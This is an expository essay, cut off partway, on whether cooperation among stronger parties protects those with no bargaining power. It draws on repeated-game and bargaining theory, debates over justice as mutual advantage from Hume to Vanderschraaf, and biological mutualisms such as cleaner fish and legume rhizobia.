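# Whether cooperation among the powerful protects the weak

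## What cooperation rests on, and what it means to have no bargaining power

In cooperation, two or more parties each pass up what would serve them best at the moment, and all do better for it. Biologists study it in families and between species, economists in trade, and political scientists among states. Their explanations differ, but most assume that each party can affect the others by contributing something they want, harming them if they cheat, or leaving to deal with someone else.

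A *powerless party* is a being that has interests of its own but no means to contribute, retaliate or leave. There are many such beings, including an orphaned infant, a nestling in a tree that someone means to fell, and a person who will be born in two hundred years. Whether agreements among stronger parties ever protect the powerless is partly a theoretical question and partly an empirical one. Three facts about any given case help answer it: what the weak party could offer or withhold, who else had a reason to protect it, and what it received.

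### Families and repeated dealings

Families are the exception to the premise. A newborn has nothing to trade and gets years of care all the same. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which natural selection favours help of this kind, which biologists now call Hamilton's rule:

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in one has an identical copy, by common descent, in the other. Between parent and child, or between full siblings, r is one half, and between first cousins it is one eighth. So a gene that leads its bearer to give up one offspring will tend to spread if a sibling gains more than two, or a cousin more than eight. The inequality does not depend on what the relative can do in return, which is why kinship can protect the helpless. But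 between strangers r is close to zero, so almost no benefit is large enough for such a gene to spread.

Unrelated parties need some other reason to hold back, and the standard one is that they will meet again. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. An online textbook chapter, *Repeated Games*, uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, a party gets more by defecting whatever the other side does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested parties get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

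Repetition changes this if the parties care enough about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care: a payoff one round away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. Suppose each side follows a "grim trigger", cooperating until the other defects and from then on defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

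δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At that value, cooperation and defection are each worth 6. At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, while at δ = 0.3 cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because, as the Northwestern University course chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium.

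The threshold depends mainly on P, the cheat's payoff in each round after the victim stops cooperating. P is low only because the victim *can* stop, and it rises as the victim becomes less able to. At P = 2 the threshold is two thirds. At P = 3 it reaches 1, which no party that prefers a payoff now to the same payoff later can meet. If the victim can do nothing at all, the cheat collects 5 in every round, so P equals T and the formula's denominator is zero. Exploitation is then worth 5/(1 − δ) and cooperation 3/(1 − δ), so exploitation is worth more at every value of δ. The gap grows with patience, from 4 units at δ = 0.5 to 20 units at δ = 0.9, so a far-sighted exploiter has more to lose by turning cooperative than a short-sighted one.

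Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, describes how such an arrangement can last even between people who are nominally free. The weaker side accepts the sucker's payoff every round because its next-best alternative is worse. In the example, the two sides' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 a round, but the stronger side has no reason to object because its own payoff rises from 3 to 5. In Ertürk's model, the stronger side cooperates only when cooperation adds more to its payoff than shifting costs on to the weaker side would. The weaker side is therefore treated well only if it is useful enough to the stronger side or if something limits how much cost the stronger side can shift.

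The folk theorem, the most general result about repetition, has the same gap. In the version in *Repeated Games*, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs in which each gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. That set is very large when both sides can hurt each other, but a party that nobody can hold below 5 has no reason to accept 3.

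### Reputation among traders

People other than the victim can punish a cheat. Merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean sent goods to agents in ports they could not watch, and an agent could disappear with the cargo or lie about the price it fetched. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues from letters preserved in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, that one group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribis, dealt with this mainly through a shared reputation system, in which an agent who cheated one of them stood to lose the business of the rest. One trader, Abūn ben Sadaqa, was suspected of embezzling another's money and later wrote that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him.

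Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would refuse to hire a known cheat, out of self-interest rather than loyalty. If everyone expects that nobody will hire a known cheat, the cheat has little future business to lose and is more likely to cheat his next employer. Each merchant therefore does better to hire someone else, which sustains the expectation. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, object that no surviving case shows such a coalition at work and that the Maghribis combined reputation with courts much as European merchants did. Greif contests this reading document by document.

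Whatever the Maghribis did, the reasoning behind the boycott doesn't require the victim to be a merchant. If everyone expected that nobody would hire a man who had robbed a beggar, the robber would have little future business to lose by cheating an employer, so each merchant would do better to avoid him. So a group of stronger parties could in principle protect beings who have no power at all, through a *sanction* (a penalty that others impose on a partner who cheats) that each of them could apply at little loss to themselves. The reasoning doesn't explain why merchants would settle on that rule. They had an obvious reason to punish theft from merchants, and a rule covering only themselves would sustain itself just as well.

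A boycott can also restrain someone stronger than any of its members. Ertürk (2010), in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful*, takes from Greif's work the case of a medieval ruler who wants to attract foreign merchants but is tempted to plunder them one at a time once they arrive. No single merchant can stop him, but together they can if they would all stay away in response. The ruler gains too, because the threat holds him to a promise that serves his long-term interest. Ertürk argues more broadly that a credible threat to punish requires a rough balance of power, which the weak can sometimes create by combining. But combining doesn't help them, however many they are, unless they already have something worth withholding.

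### Splitting a hundred units

How much a party gets from an agreement is a separate question from whether there is an agreement. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the standard treatment of how much each side gets, starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they make no deal. It imposes three main conditions on the outcome. No other available bargain may be better for both sides. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen must not change the result. Where the two positions are symmetrical, the gains must be equal. Nash proved that only one bargain meets all three conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

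Where the parties are dividing something like money, which each values in proportion to the amount, the rule is simple. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal adds. For a stronger and a weaker party dividing 100 units:

| Without a deal (strong, weak) | What a deal adds | Nash's split (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| 90, 0 | 10 | 95, 5 |
| 100, 0 | 0 | 100, 0 |

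The middle row could describe a strong party that can seize all 100 units but would waste ten of them overcoming resistance. A deal avoids that waste, and the two sides split the ten units equally, which gives the weak party its 5. In the bottom row, the strong party can take everything without waste, so a deal would save nothing and it has no reason to negotiate. *Bargaining power*, in its simplest form, is what a party can gain in a deal because it can help, harm, refuse or leave the other side.

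Threats change the split by the same arithmetic. If the strong party would get nothing without a deal but could, without losing anything itself, leave the weak party 50 units worse off, the disagreement point is (0, −50) and the split moves from 50/50 to 75/25. The strong party gets a larger share without contributing more, because refusing the deal is now worse for the weak party.

Nash's original paper leaves out force. It assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, and it considers only situations in which both could gain, so it does not cover the bottom row. In one of its examples, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and the solution has Bill give a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's values for the goods, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. But everything Jack owns is worth 22 to Bill, so if Bill could take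 it without Jack's consent, he would gain 22 instead of 12 and keep his own things.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats, and later economists have paid closer attention to where the disagreement point comes from. Esteban and Sakovics describe it as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail. A strike or a war would fit this description. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that Nash's result still holds if one replaces the condition that no available bargain be better for both sides with individual rationality, which is roughly the condition that nobody accepts less than the disagreement point. This condition is useful to a party that can look after itself when talks fail, but it guarantees a powerless party only what the stronger side decides to leave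 it.

### Four kinds of weak party

"Weak" covers several positions that are treated very differently in these models, and one person can pass through all of them. Ertürk's 2010 paper begins its argument with an unskilled migrant labourer whose employer cheats him of his day's wages and who cannot realistically expect help from the law.

As he stands, the labourer is *weak but useful*. The employer wants his work and so has a reason to hire him and keep him fit for it, but no reason to pay him once the day is over. Being useful gives someone bargaining power only to the extent that they can withhold their contribution, as a worker does by refusing to work. If others can simply extract a being's contribution, that being has very little bargaining power, however valuable the contribution is.

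Now suppose that he has relatives nearby who would take his side against the employer, as Ertürk suggests, or that another farm is hiring. He is then *weak but able to punish or leave*. In the repeated game, he has pushed P back down. The other farm is an *outside option*, another partner or way of living to which a party can turn, and it can help him even if he never takes it. In Ertürk's 2016 model, a heavier burden makes leaving worthwhile sooner for the weaker side, so a stronger side that wants the relationship to last imposes less than it could. When alternatives disappear, the weaker side stays longer and bears more. Biologists find something similar between species, called *partner choice*, in which organisms choose whom to deal with, rewarding good partners and isolating bad ones.

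Suppose instead that an injury leaves him unable to work, travel or fight. He now has no bargaining power, but a church or a trade union may take up his cause. He is then *powerless with an advocate*. An advocate is a party with power of its own that cares about a powerless party and acts for it. Parents are the most familiar example, and Hamilton's rule explains why so many of them act for their children. An advocate can alter the split of the hundred units. If it can reduce the strong party's payoff from mistreating him by ten units, the disagreement point goes from (100, 0) back to (90, 0), and there are again ten units to negotiate over. How much of that gain reaches the injured man depends on how strong the advocate is, how much it cares about him, and what else it wants from the same employer, since it may trade his claim away for something it values more.

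If neither the church nor the union speaks for him, he is *powerless without an advocate*, and none of the mechanisms above gives anyone a reason to treat him well. David Hume imagined a species in this position, rational creatures too weak ever to make their resentment felt.

Protecting a being's interests also differs from keeping it alive or keeping its kind numerous. An employer who wants the labourer back tomorrow has a reason to feed him tonight, but no reason to relieve pain that doesn't slow his work. A population can grow while every member of it lives badly. A limit on how many animals people may kill can save a species without changing how any one animal dies. Even Hamilton's rule measures both what the helper loses and what its relative gains in offspring, so selection among kin favours the comfort of descendants only as far as it affects their number. A record of what a weak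 party received therefore has to cover both whether it survived and how well it lived, because one can improve while the other worsens.

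## Contract theories of justice and people who cannot contribute

In section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to resist anything people did to them. He concluded that the laws of humanity would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage". But justice would not restrain how people treated them, and the creatures could hold no right or property against such "arbitrary lords".

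The same conclusion is a problem for later *mutual advantage* theories, which hold that the rules of justice are those that benefit every party to them. A being that can neither help nor hurt the others seems not to qualify as a party. Philosophers call this the Vulnerability Objection, and Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, counts it among the main reasons such theories have never become dominant.

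### Why Hume left the creatures outside justice

Hume wanted to prove that public utility is the sole origin of justice. He imagined conditions in which rules of property would no longer be useful and asked whether anyone would keep them. If food and shelter were unlimited, nobody would bother to divide them up. In a famine, people would take what they needed to survive. His case of extreme inequality is a species of rational creatures too weak to resist humans. Humans could take whatever they liked from them without inconvenience, so a rule against taking would be useless.

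Justice would be useless to the masters but very useful to the creatures. Hume's conclusion therefore follows only if "public utility" leaves out the creatures' interests, or if he was asking what leads people to adopt rules of justice rather than what would be best overall. The second reading fits his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in which people slowly come to respect one another's possessions through repeated experience of the trouble that follows when they don't, which the masters never have.

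Hume applied the thought experiment to real groups. He thought it plainly described the position of humans towards animals. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought them mistaken, perhaps because the native peoples could trade and fight. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume wrote too little about the case for anyone to know how he would have defended the charge of injustice. Hume also thought that men in many countries were strong enough together to keep women without property, but that women usually escaped this by charming individual men out of the alliance, so he traced women's rights too to their influence over the people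 who could withhold them.

Interpreters disagree about how serious a problem the passage is for Hume's theory. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), a book-length defence of the mutual advantage view, Peter Vanderschraaf reads Hume as admitting a conflict between his theory and the common judgement that justice owes vulnerable people something. Sugden sees no conflict, because he reads the *Treatise* as a work of psychology. Hume used "justice" for the rules of property, transfer by consent and promising, which needed a special explanation because no natural impulse leads people to follow them. Sympathy already explains why people care for children and relieve the destitute. On this reading, a father's duty to his child is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay, and the two differ only in what causes the feeling of obligation. Sugden adds that eighteenth-century British law required every parish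 to relieve its destitute and care for pauper children, at the expense of local property owners.

This answers the charge that Hume left the creatures with no moral claim. It doesn't show that the claim would protect them, and Hume himself wrote that only their masters' compassion and kindness would restrain their masters. The poor law is weak evidence that such a claim protects people, because many of those it relieved could go back to work, or riot, and most of the rest had neighbours or relatives among those who paid.

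### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier accepted Hume's conclusion and built a theory around it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he asked what constraints rational people would accept if each took no interest in anyone else's interests. His answer was a bargain over the *cooperative surplus*, which is what people produce together beyond what they could get separately. Each person starts by claiming the most they could get without driving the others away. Each person's concession is measured as a fraction of what they stood to gain, and they settle where the largest concession is as small as possible. When two people divide money, they split the gains equally, as in Nash's solution.

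Gauthier excluded from the parties' starting positions any advantage that one had gained by making another worse off. He illustrated the reason with a story about masters who hold slaves by force. Because coercion uses up resources, the masters propose a deal that would leave both sides better off, in which they give up coercion and the slaves go on serving voluntarily. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep a bargain that only reproduces what force had achieved. Masters who want willing service therefore have to offer terms that free people would accept, but this reasoning does not apply to people whose service nobody wants.

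Gauthier drew that conclusion himself. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In bargaining terms, the stronger side can already take all hundred units, so a deal with them adds nothing to divide. He told readers who found this intuitively wrong to ask what weight an intuition could have if morality was to be part of the theory of rational choice.

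Gauthier also left affection out of the bargain to protect people. Van Schoelandt (2022) notes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that he saw how fellow-feeling can expose a person to exploitation. A mother who will look after her disabled son on any terms protects him while she lives, but she is in a poor position to demand help from others, because they know she will care for him without it.

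### Claims that do not depend on contribution

Allen Buchanan replied in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that Gauthier had picked the wrong ground for moral claims. Under justice as reciprocity, only people who contribute to the surplus, or are able to, have a claim on social resources. Subject-centred justice instead bases a person's basic claims on facts about the individual, such as needs and capacities, that are unrelated to the power to benefit or harm others.

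Put that way, the dispute is a clash of intuitions, which Gauthier had already refused to count. Buchanan's further argument, that who can contribute depends on how people have chosen to cooperate, is harder to dismiss. Eriksson gives the example of someone who cannot walk, who is much less disabled in a society full of ramps than in one full of stairs. Similarly, a person who struggles with abstract reasoning might do well where most work is physical. If the choice of economy helps determine who counts as a contributor, that choice can itself be unjust, and a theory that takes the contributors as its starting point cannot account for that injustice.

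A defender of mutual advantage can reply that the parties will redesign their society whenever doing so benefits them. Eriksson works out what this implies: contributors will build a ramp or fund rehabilitation only if the extra work they get in return is worth more to them than the cost. If a ramp costs them 100 and returns 90, they won't build it. Some people will also be unable to contribute much under any design.

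John Rawls was less willing than Gauthier to let bargaining power determine what is just. The parties in his theory choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". But he too assumed, at least to begin with, that everyone is a fully cooperating member of society over a complete life. Under this assumption, the parties know that they are not severely disabled from birth, so they have no reason to choose principles that protect people who are. Rawls accepted that his theory might not cover every case of right and wrong.

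Martha Nussbaum objected to this postponement in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that contract theorists conflate the people who make the principles with the people the principles are for, and she started instead from the capabilities that a life with dignity requires, for animals as well as humans. Cynthia Stark proposed a smaller change in 2007. She would keep Rawls's assumption while the parties choose basic principles but drop it when they write a constitution, so that they take severely disabled people into account at that stage.

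Buchanan, Nussbaum and Stark all give reasons why the powerless have claims, but none of them was trying to explain why a self-interested stronger party would honour those claims. Vanderschraaf did try to explain this, while still assuming that the stronger party is self-interested.

### A sickness fund with members who cannot pay

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that critics have read an extra premise into the theory, which he calls the Contribution Requirement: only people who can and do contribute have any claim on the surplus. A system of mutual advantage does have to withhold benefits from people who refuse to do their part, or nobody would bother to do theirs. But someone who cannot contribute has not refused, so the parties could agree to a weaker rule that requires people to contribute only if they can.

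Sugden's Mutual Aid Game shows most simply how people could keep following such a rule. He based it on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workmates took up a collection for anyone too sick to work. In each period, one of n workers, picked at random, falls sick, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. A contribution costs the giver c and is worth b to the sick worker, with b well above c. After each period, the game continues with probability π. Everyone starts in good standing. A worker who skips a collection for someone in good standing loses his own good standing until he next makes a required contribution. Nobody collects for a worker in bad standing.

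Skipping saves c today. The risk is that the worker falls sick before he has restored his standing, in which case he gets nothing from the other n − 1. Working out that expected loss and setting it against c gives the condition for contributing to be worthwhile:

π ≥ nc / [(n − 1)b + c]

With ten workers, b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 10/28, or about 0.36.

Now suppose that some of the ten can fall sick but can never contribute, and the group treats them as always in good standing. If m of the ten can pay, each can expect m − 1 contributions when sick instead of nine, so m replaces n in the bracket. With two members who cannot pay, the threshold rises to 10/22, or 0.45. With five, it is 0.77. With six, it reaches 1 and the fund collapses, because a paying member puts in as much as he can expect to get out. Up to that point, each paying member has a selfish reason to help a colleague who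 will never help anyone, because he would lose his own cover if he refused.

### The Provider-Recipient Game

Vanderschraaf's own model, the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, which Eriksson describes in full, replaces the collection with meetings between pairs. In each period every member meets a partner, usually a new one. One of the two, the *provider*, has produced a good and proposes how to divide it with the other, the *recipient*. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, so that neither gets anything. An inactive recipient can do nothing and gets whatever the provider leaves. Members get their roles at random, and most occupy all of them over time, but some may be inactive in every period of their lives.

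Under the members' rule, a provider offers half to an innocent recipient, whether active or not, and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one.

Eriksson does not report the payoffs, but one of the book's results makes a good guess possible. Suppose that a share x of the good is worth √x to whoever gets it, so the whole good is worth 1 and each half about 0.707. Under equal sharing, a member who is a provider whenever active and who only meets inactive recipients gets 0.707 in every period. If providers share only with active recipients, this member gets 1 when active and 0 when inactive, which is worse on average if the member is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. This matches the figure of 0.2929 that Eriksson reports from the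 book for such a provider. The square root also explains why sharing creates a surplus, since two halves are worth 1.41 together and the undivided good only 1.

For a worked case, take a community of 100, of whom ten are permanently inactive. Each period has 50 providers, all drawn from the 90 ordinary members. The 50 recipients are the ten permanently inactive people, 20 ordinary members who are inactive for the moment, and 20 who are active. Here is what each kind of member gets per period, on average, under four possible rules:

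| Providers share half with | Ordinary member | Permanently inactive member |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.740 | 0 |
| active recipients only | 0.648 | 0 |
| nobody | 0.556 | 0 |

Consider first whether sharing with everyone can last. A provider who meets a permanently inactive person can keep the whole good and gain 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. From then on he is guilty. Other providers give him nothing, active recipients destroy whatever he produces, and he profits only in the periods when he is a provider and meets someone inactive. Call his average payoff after cheating g. With δ as the discount factor again, sharing is at least as good as cheating when

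δ ≥ (1 − √½) / (1 − g)

This is the earlier threshold for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation is now the undivided good, the reward is half of it and the punishment is g. In the community of 100, an ordinary member is a provider in five periods out of nine, and three out of five recipients are inactive, so g is one third and the threshold is 0.44. At δ = 0.8, sharing forever is worth 3.54 and cheating is worth 2.33. At δ = 0.3, sharing is worth 1.01 and cheating is worth 1.14, so the provider keeps everything.

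So a selfish provider can have a good reason to give half of what he has made to someone who will never do anything for him, because the other members will deal with him only if he does. This is the same mechanism as the boycott of the man who robbed a beggar, with the payoffs worked out.

The result has a weak point, because rejecting a generous offer from a guilty provider hurts the recipient too, and the rule as Eriksson describes it has no penalty for accepting. If active recipients accepted any offer, a guilty provider could keep nearly everything he produced. That would raise g to 0.56 and the threshold to 0.66, so aid would survive among fairly patient people even with this milder punishment. The number of permanently inactive members matters more. With 30 in the hundred, and the remaining recipients again split evenly between active and inactive, the threshold under the full punishment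 is 0.68. Beyond about 37, cheats meet so many people who cannot object that no degree of patience will make them share.

### Why contributors might leave some people out

Vanderschraaf compares the first row of the table with the last two. Everyone, contributor or not, does better when providers share with all recipients than when they share only with active ones or with nobody. Eriksson compares the first row with the second. Ordinary members need support when they are inactive, but they can have that and still give nothing to the ten people who will never produce anything. Dividing the same total among fewer people raises the ordinary members' average from 0.707 to 0.740.

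That arrangement is also an equilibrium. The members need only change the definition of guilt so that a provider who keeps the whole good is not guilty when the recipient is permanently inactive. The threshold for δ then falls slightly, to 0.42. A provider who still gave half to an excluded person would lose 0.293 and gain nothing.

Both rules are therefore stable among reasonably patient people, and so is sharing with nobody. Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf never explains why egoists would set up the punishments that support the more generous rule. She observes that almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium with the right punishments. Her point holds in this model. Suppose the rule required a provider who met a permanently inactive person to burn half the good. The inactive person would get nothing, but the same threat would enforce the rule at the same threshold of 0.44, because the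 provider's incentive to comply doesn't depend on the recipient's welfare.

Something other than the punishments must determine which rule a community gets. One possibility is ignorance about who is permanently inactive. If nobody could tell permanent inactivity from a long illness, members would have to share with all inactive people or with none, and they would choose to share. Even if they could tell, excluding the permanently inactive would gain each ordinary member only 0.033 a period, so it isn't worth doing if checking lowers their payoff by more than that. Eriksson thinks something like this may explain how humans evolved the intuition that one should share with the helpless, but she also thinks people with severe and permanent disabilities are usually rather easy to identify in a modern society.

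Fear for their own future also gives contributors some reason to protect people who cannot contribute. A member who expected to spend more than about 4.4 per cent of future periods in the excluded group would prefer the rule that covers everyone. But Eriksson notes that contributors could write a policy that covers people who become disabled later in life and leaves out people disabled from birth.

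Whether a mutual-aid fund includes people who cannot contribute might also depend on its history. Sugden imagines mutual aid beginning with tacit agreements between pairs, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest, and then spreading. Nobody would make such an agreement with a person who could give nothing back, so these people would be excluded at first. He suggests two ways a fund could later come to include them. Members might take "a small mental step" from the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute to the rule that everyone should contribute if they can. Or they might find it inhumane to turn such people away. Once the wider rule is in place, self-interest is enough to make each member follow it.

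Self-interest keeps individual contributors from breaking the wider rule, which requires them to share with the permanently inactive, but it does not keep them from abolishing the rule together. If they met and announced that this sharing was no longer compulsory, every one of them would gain, and nobody with any power in the game would have a reason to object.

Some philosophers have tried to include vulnerable people in the contract by arguing that they contribute after all. Eriksson considers several versions of this argument. Disabled people might add to the general level of trust in a society, but so does anyone else who is trusting. They might give love to those who support them, but then a person's share would depend on being lovable, or on having lovable providers, and a provider could mistreat them and still feel loved. They might count because their parents love them, but this would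 no longer hold once the parents died. Or they might contribute by obeying the law. Vanderschraaf himself rejects this last suggestion, since nobody needs to reward a person for refraining from harm that the person couldn't do anyway. In each version, the contributors still include only people who give them more than they take.

### Possible protection and guaranteed protection

Van Schoelandt separates three charges that critics tend to treat as one. The first is that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect vulnerable people. A single working model is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf has supplied one. The second is that such a system does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this but argues that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. The third is that protection is improbable. In response, he calls for research into the conditions that make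 inclusion more or less likely.

The concession is larger than it may seem, because the critics originally judged that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every situation where justice applies. An example of a community that happens to include the vulnerable doesn't meet that demand. A neighbouring community that excludes them would be just as stable and, by the same theory, apparently just as fair. Gauthier could accept this because he gave such judgements no weight. It is harder for Vanderschraaf to accept, since he agrees that a theory under which the vulnerable get nothing is not a proper account of justice.

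Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf is inconsistent. His *Strategic Justice* criticises Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of his bargain, when a pure theory of mutual advantage ought to derive them. She argues that replacing "contribute" with "contribute if you can" brings in a moral assumption in the same way, because rational egoists would have no reason to prefer the gentler wording. Vanderschraaf does use a formal test to narrow the possible agreements, admitting only those that the parties would not need to renegotiate if the surplus grew or shrank. Equal sharing passes, but so do other agreements. By his own account, he has shown that rational, self-interested people can agree to share equally, not that they will. Eriksson (2024) returned to the objection in a Swedish journal and held that none of the replies solves the problem.

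Sugden questions whether the fund should be called mutually advantageous, because he finds it self-evident that the relationship between those who can pay into it and those who can't is not. Yet the fund passes the test he takes from Hume, since every member, able or not, does better with it than with no fund. The contributors do worse, however, than they would under a rule that left out the permanently inactive. Egoists who could choose either rule would compare the two, so this comparison is the one that matters for whether they would choose to protect anyone. Sugden doesn't mind what the rule is called, provided that people keep it and feel obliged to.

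Eriksson treats Vanderschraaf's agents as purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes Vanderschraaf as allowing altruism and concern for a community. In the worked example, a very small amount of either could change the result if members vote on a rule. A provider deciding alone, with no threat of punishment, gives up 0.293 so that one person can have 0.707. To do that willingly, he must value the other's welfare at about 41 per cent of his own. A member with the deciding vote on the community's rule gives up only 0.033 a period, and ten people get 0.707 each. That member need only value their welfare at half of one per cent of his own, or a little under one per cent if he also minds what the other contributors lose. People who would cheat a helpless stranger in private could therefore still vote for a rule that forbids it, and once the rule was in force they would have a selfish reason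 to obey. The figures depend on there being few people to support and many to share the burden.

### How many beings the theory might include

Vanderschraaf argues that without the Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might require its members to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. While his critics worry that the theory excludes too many, he concludes that the real problem for its defenders is that it "threatens to be too inclusive".

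This follows from the game because the model defines a permanently inactive recipient only as one that can do nothing, and an embryo or a hen fits that description as well as a disabled adult does. In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf expects communities to limit membership to humans in practice because the species boundary is a salient place to draw the line. But a salient line only helps people coordinate on the same rule, and they have also coordinated on narrower lines, including race, sex and religion.

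The number of recipients also limits what a boycott can enforce. In the example, equal sharing broke down when the permanently inactive passed about 37 in every hundred, and farmed animals outnumber people several times over. The threat of a boycott could not make providers give half of everything they produce to so many recipients. Providers would gain less by breaking a less demanding duty, such as a ban on one painful practice, so the same threat could enforce it for many more beings.

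## Symbiosis: what weaker partners receive

Vanderschraaf's providers share because everyone in their community follows the same rule about whom to punish. Members of different species have no such common rule, yet many exchange food, shelter or protection throughout their lives. Biologists call a close and lasting association between species a *symbiosis*, and a *mutualism* if both sides do better together than apart. The two sides are often very unequal, and one may be able to starve or digest the other. What the weaker side gets then depends on what it can do for itself and what the stronger side needs.

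### Markets without contracts

In the 1990s the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein suggested that many of these exchanges work like markets. In *Biological trade and markets* (2016), they argue that mutual benefit alone doesn't explain them. An organism may reject one partner because another offers more. Animals and plants also have no binding contracts, so the terms of trade have to hold even if every trader does whatever leaves it the most offspring. Hammerstein and Noë propose that partner choice makes the terms hold, and it also makes traders on the same side compete.

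This implies that a trader's share depends on its alternatives. Grinsted and Field (2017) tested the idea in the field in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*. A subordinate female paper wasp helps a dominant breeder, partly by foraging, in return for group membership. The researchers freed up nesting sites and added potential nesting partners across whole subpopulations, which gave subordinates more alternatives. The subordinates then foraged less, as the theory predicts when dominants have to compete for help.

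Partner choice doesn't always protect honest partners. *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of game-theory models, notes that a cheat can also switch partners, exploiting one after another. Partner choice works against cheats only if their victims can detect them or if cheats lose something by switching.

Biologists measure what each partner receives as *fitness*, the number of descendants an organism leaves. In practice they often use a substitute such as growth rate or cell count. Like Hamilton's rule, fitness leaves out how well an individual lives. Bacteria and algae probably have no interests, so neither an experimenter who starves them nor a host that exploits them wrongs them. Experiments on them are still informative because the experimenter can often separate the partners and measure directly how each does alone. This is the disagreement point, which historians of human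 relationships can usually only guess at.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, its "clients". Some clients visit a cleaner many times a day, and one species of rabbitfish averages 144 daily visits, according to *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish*. The client gets rid of parasites that could make it ill or slow its growth. But the wrasse prefers the client's mucus, and biologists call it cheating when the wrasse eats that instead. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, so observers can estimate how often cleaners cheat by counting the jolts.

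Clients have different ways to respond when a cleaner bites them. A predatory client could eat the cleaner. A visiting client, whose home range includes several cleaning stations, typically swims away. A resident client has only one station within reach and typically chases the cleaner, as *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* describes. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter compared these groups in 2002 and found that cleaners cheated predators less than they cheated other clients.

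Visiting clients have a different advantage, which Bshary had reported a year earlier. When a visitor and a resident want cleaning at the same time, the cleaner tends to serve the visitor first. It can keep the resident waiting because the resident has nowhere else to go. But Bshary and Grutter found that a cleaner gave better service to a resident that had chased it the last time they met. In a later experiment, they replaced clients with plates of food. If the plate moved away or chased the cleaner whenever the cleaner ate its preferred food, the cleaner learned to eat more of the other food.

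Sometimes another cleaner punishes the one that cheats. Male wrasse often clean in a pair with the largest female of their harem. If the female bites the client to eat its mucus, the client leaves and the male loses a meal. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that males chase females that cheat, and that females are more cooperative when cleaning in a pair than alone. So the client gains from a punishment it doesn't carry out, much as a merchant gains from a boycott by other merchants. The male need not care about the client to do this. He punishes the female because the client can leave, so a client that had to stay would lose this protection as well.

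How much protection clients need depends on what the cleaner likes to eat. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* notes that cleaner gobies in the Caribbean prefer parasites to mucus. A client that could neither leave nor fight back could still expect reasonable service from a goby, at least while its parasites lasted. In contrast, *To clean or not to clean* reports that bluestreak wrasse often bit clients at a tidal site where they also pecked at coral, and concludes that the wrasse there had partly given up cleaning as a way of getting food. A cleaner with another source of food may have less reason to keep its clients, although the observations don't establish that this caused the biting.

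### Bacteria in the roots of legumes

Peas, beans and other legumes house soil bacteria called *rhizobia* in small root swellings called *nodules*. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. When a nodule dies, the bacteria that have multiplied inside it return to the soil. The plant controls how much food each nodule gets, while the bacteria can do little except supply nitrogen or fail to.

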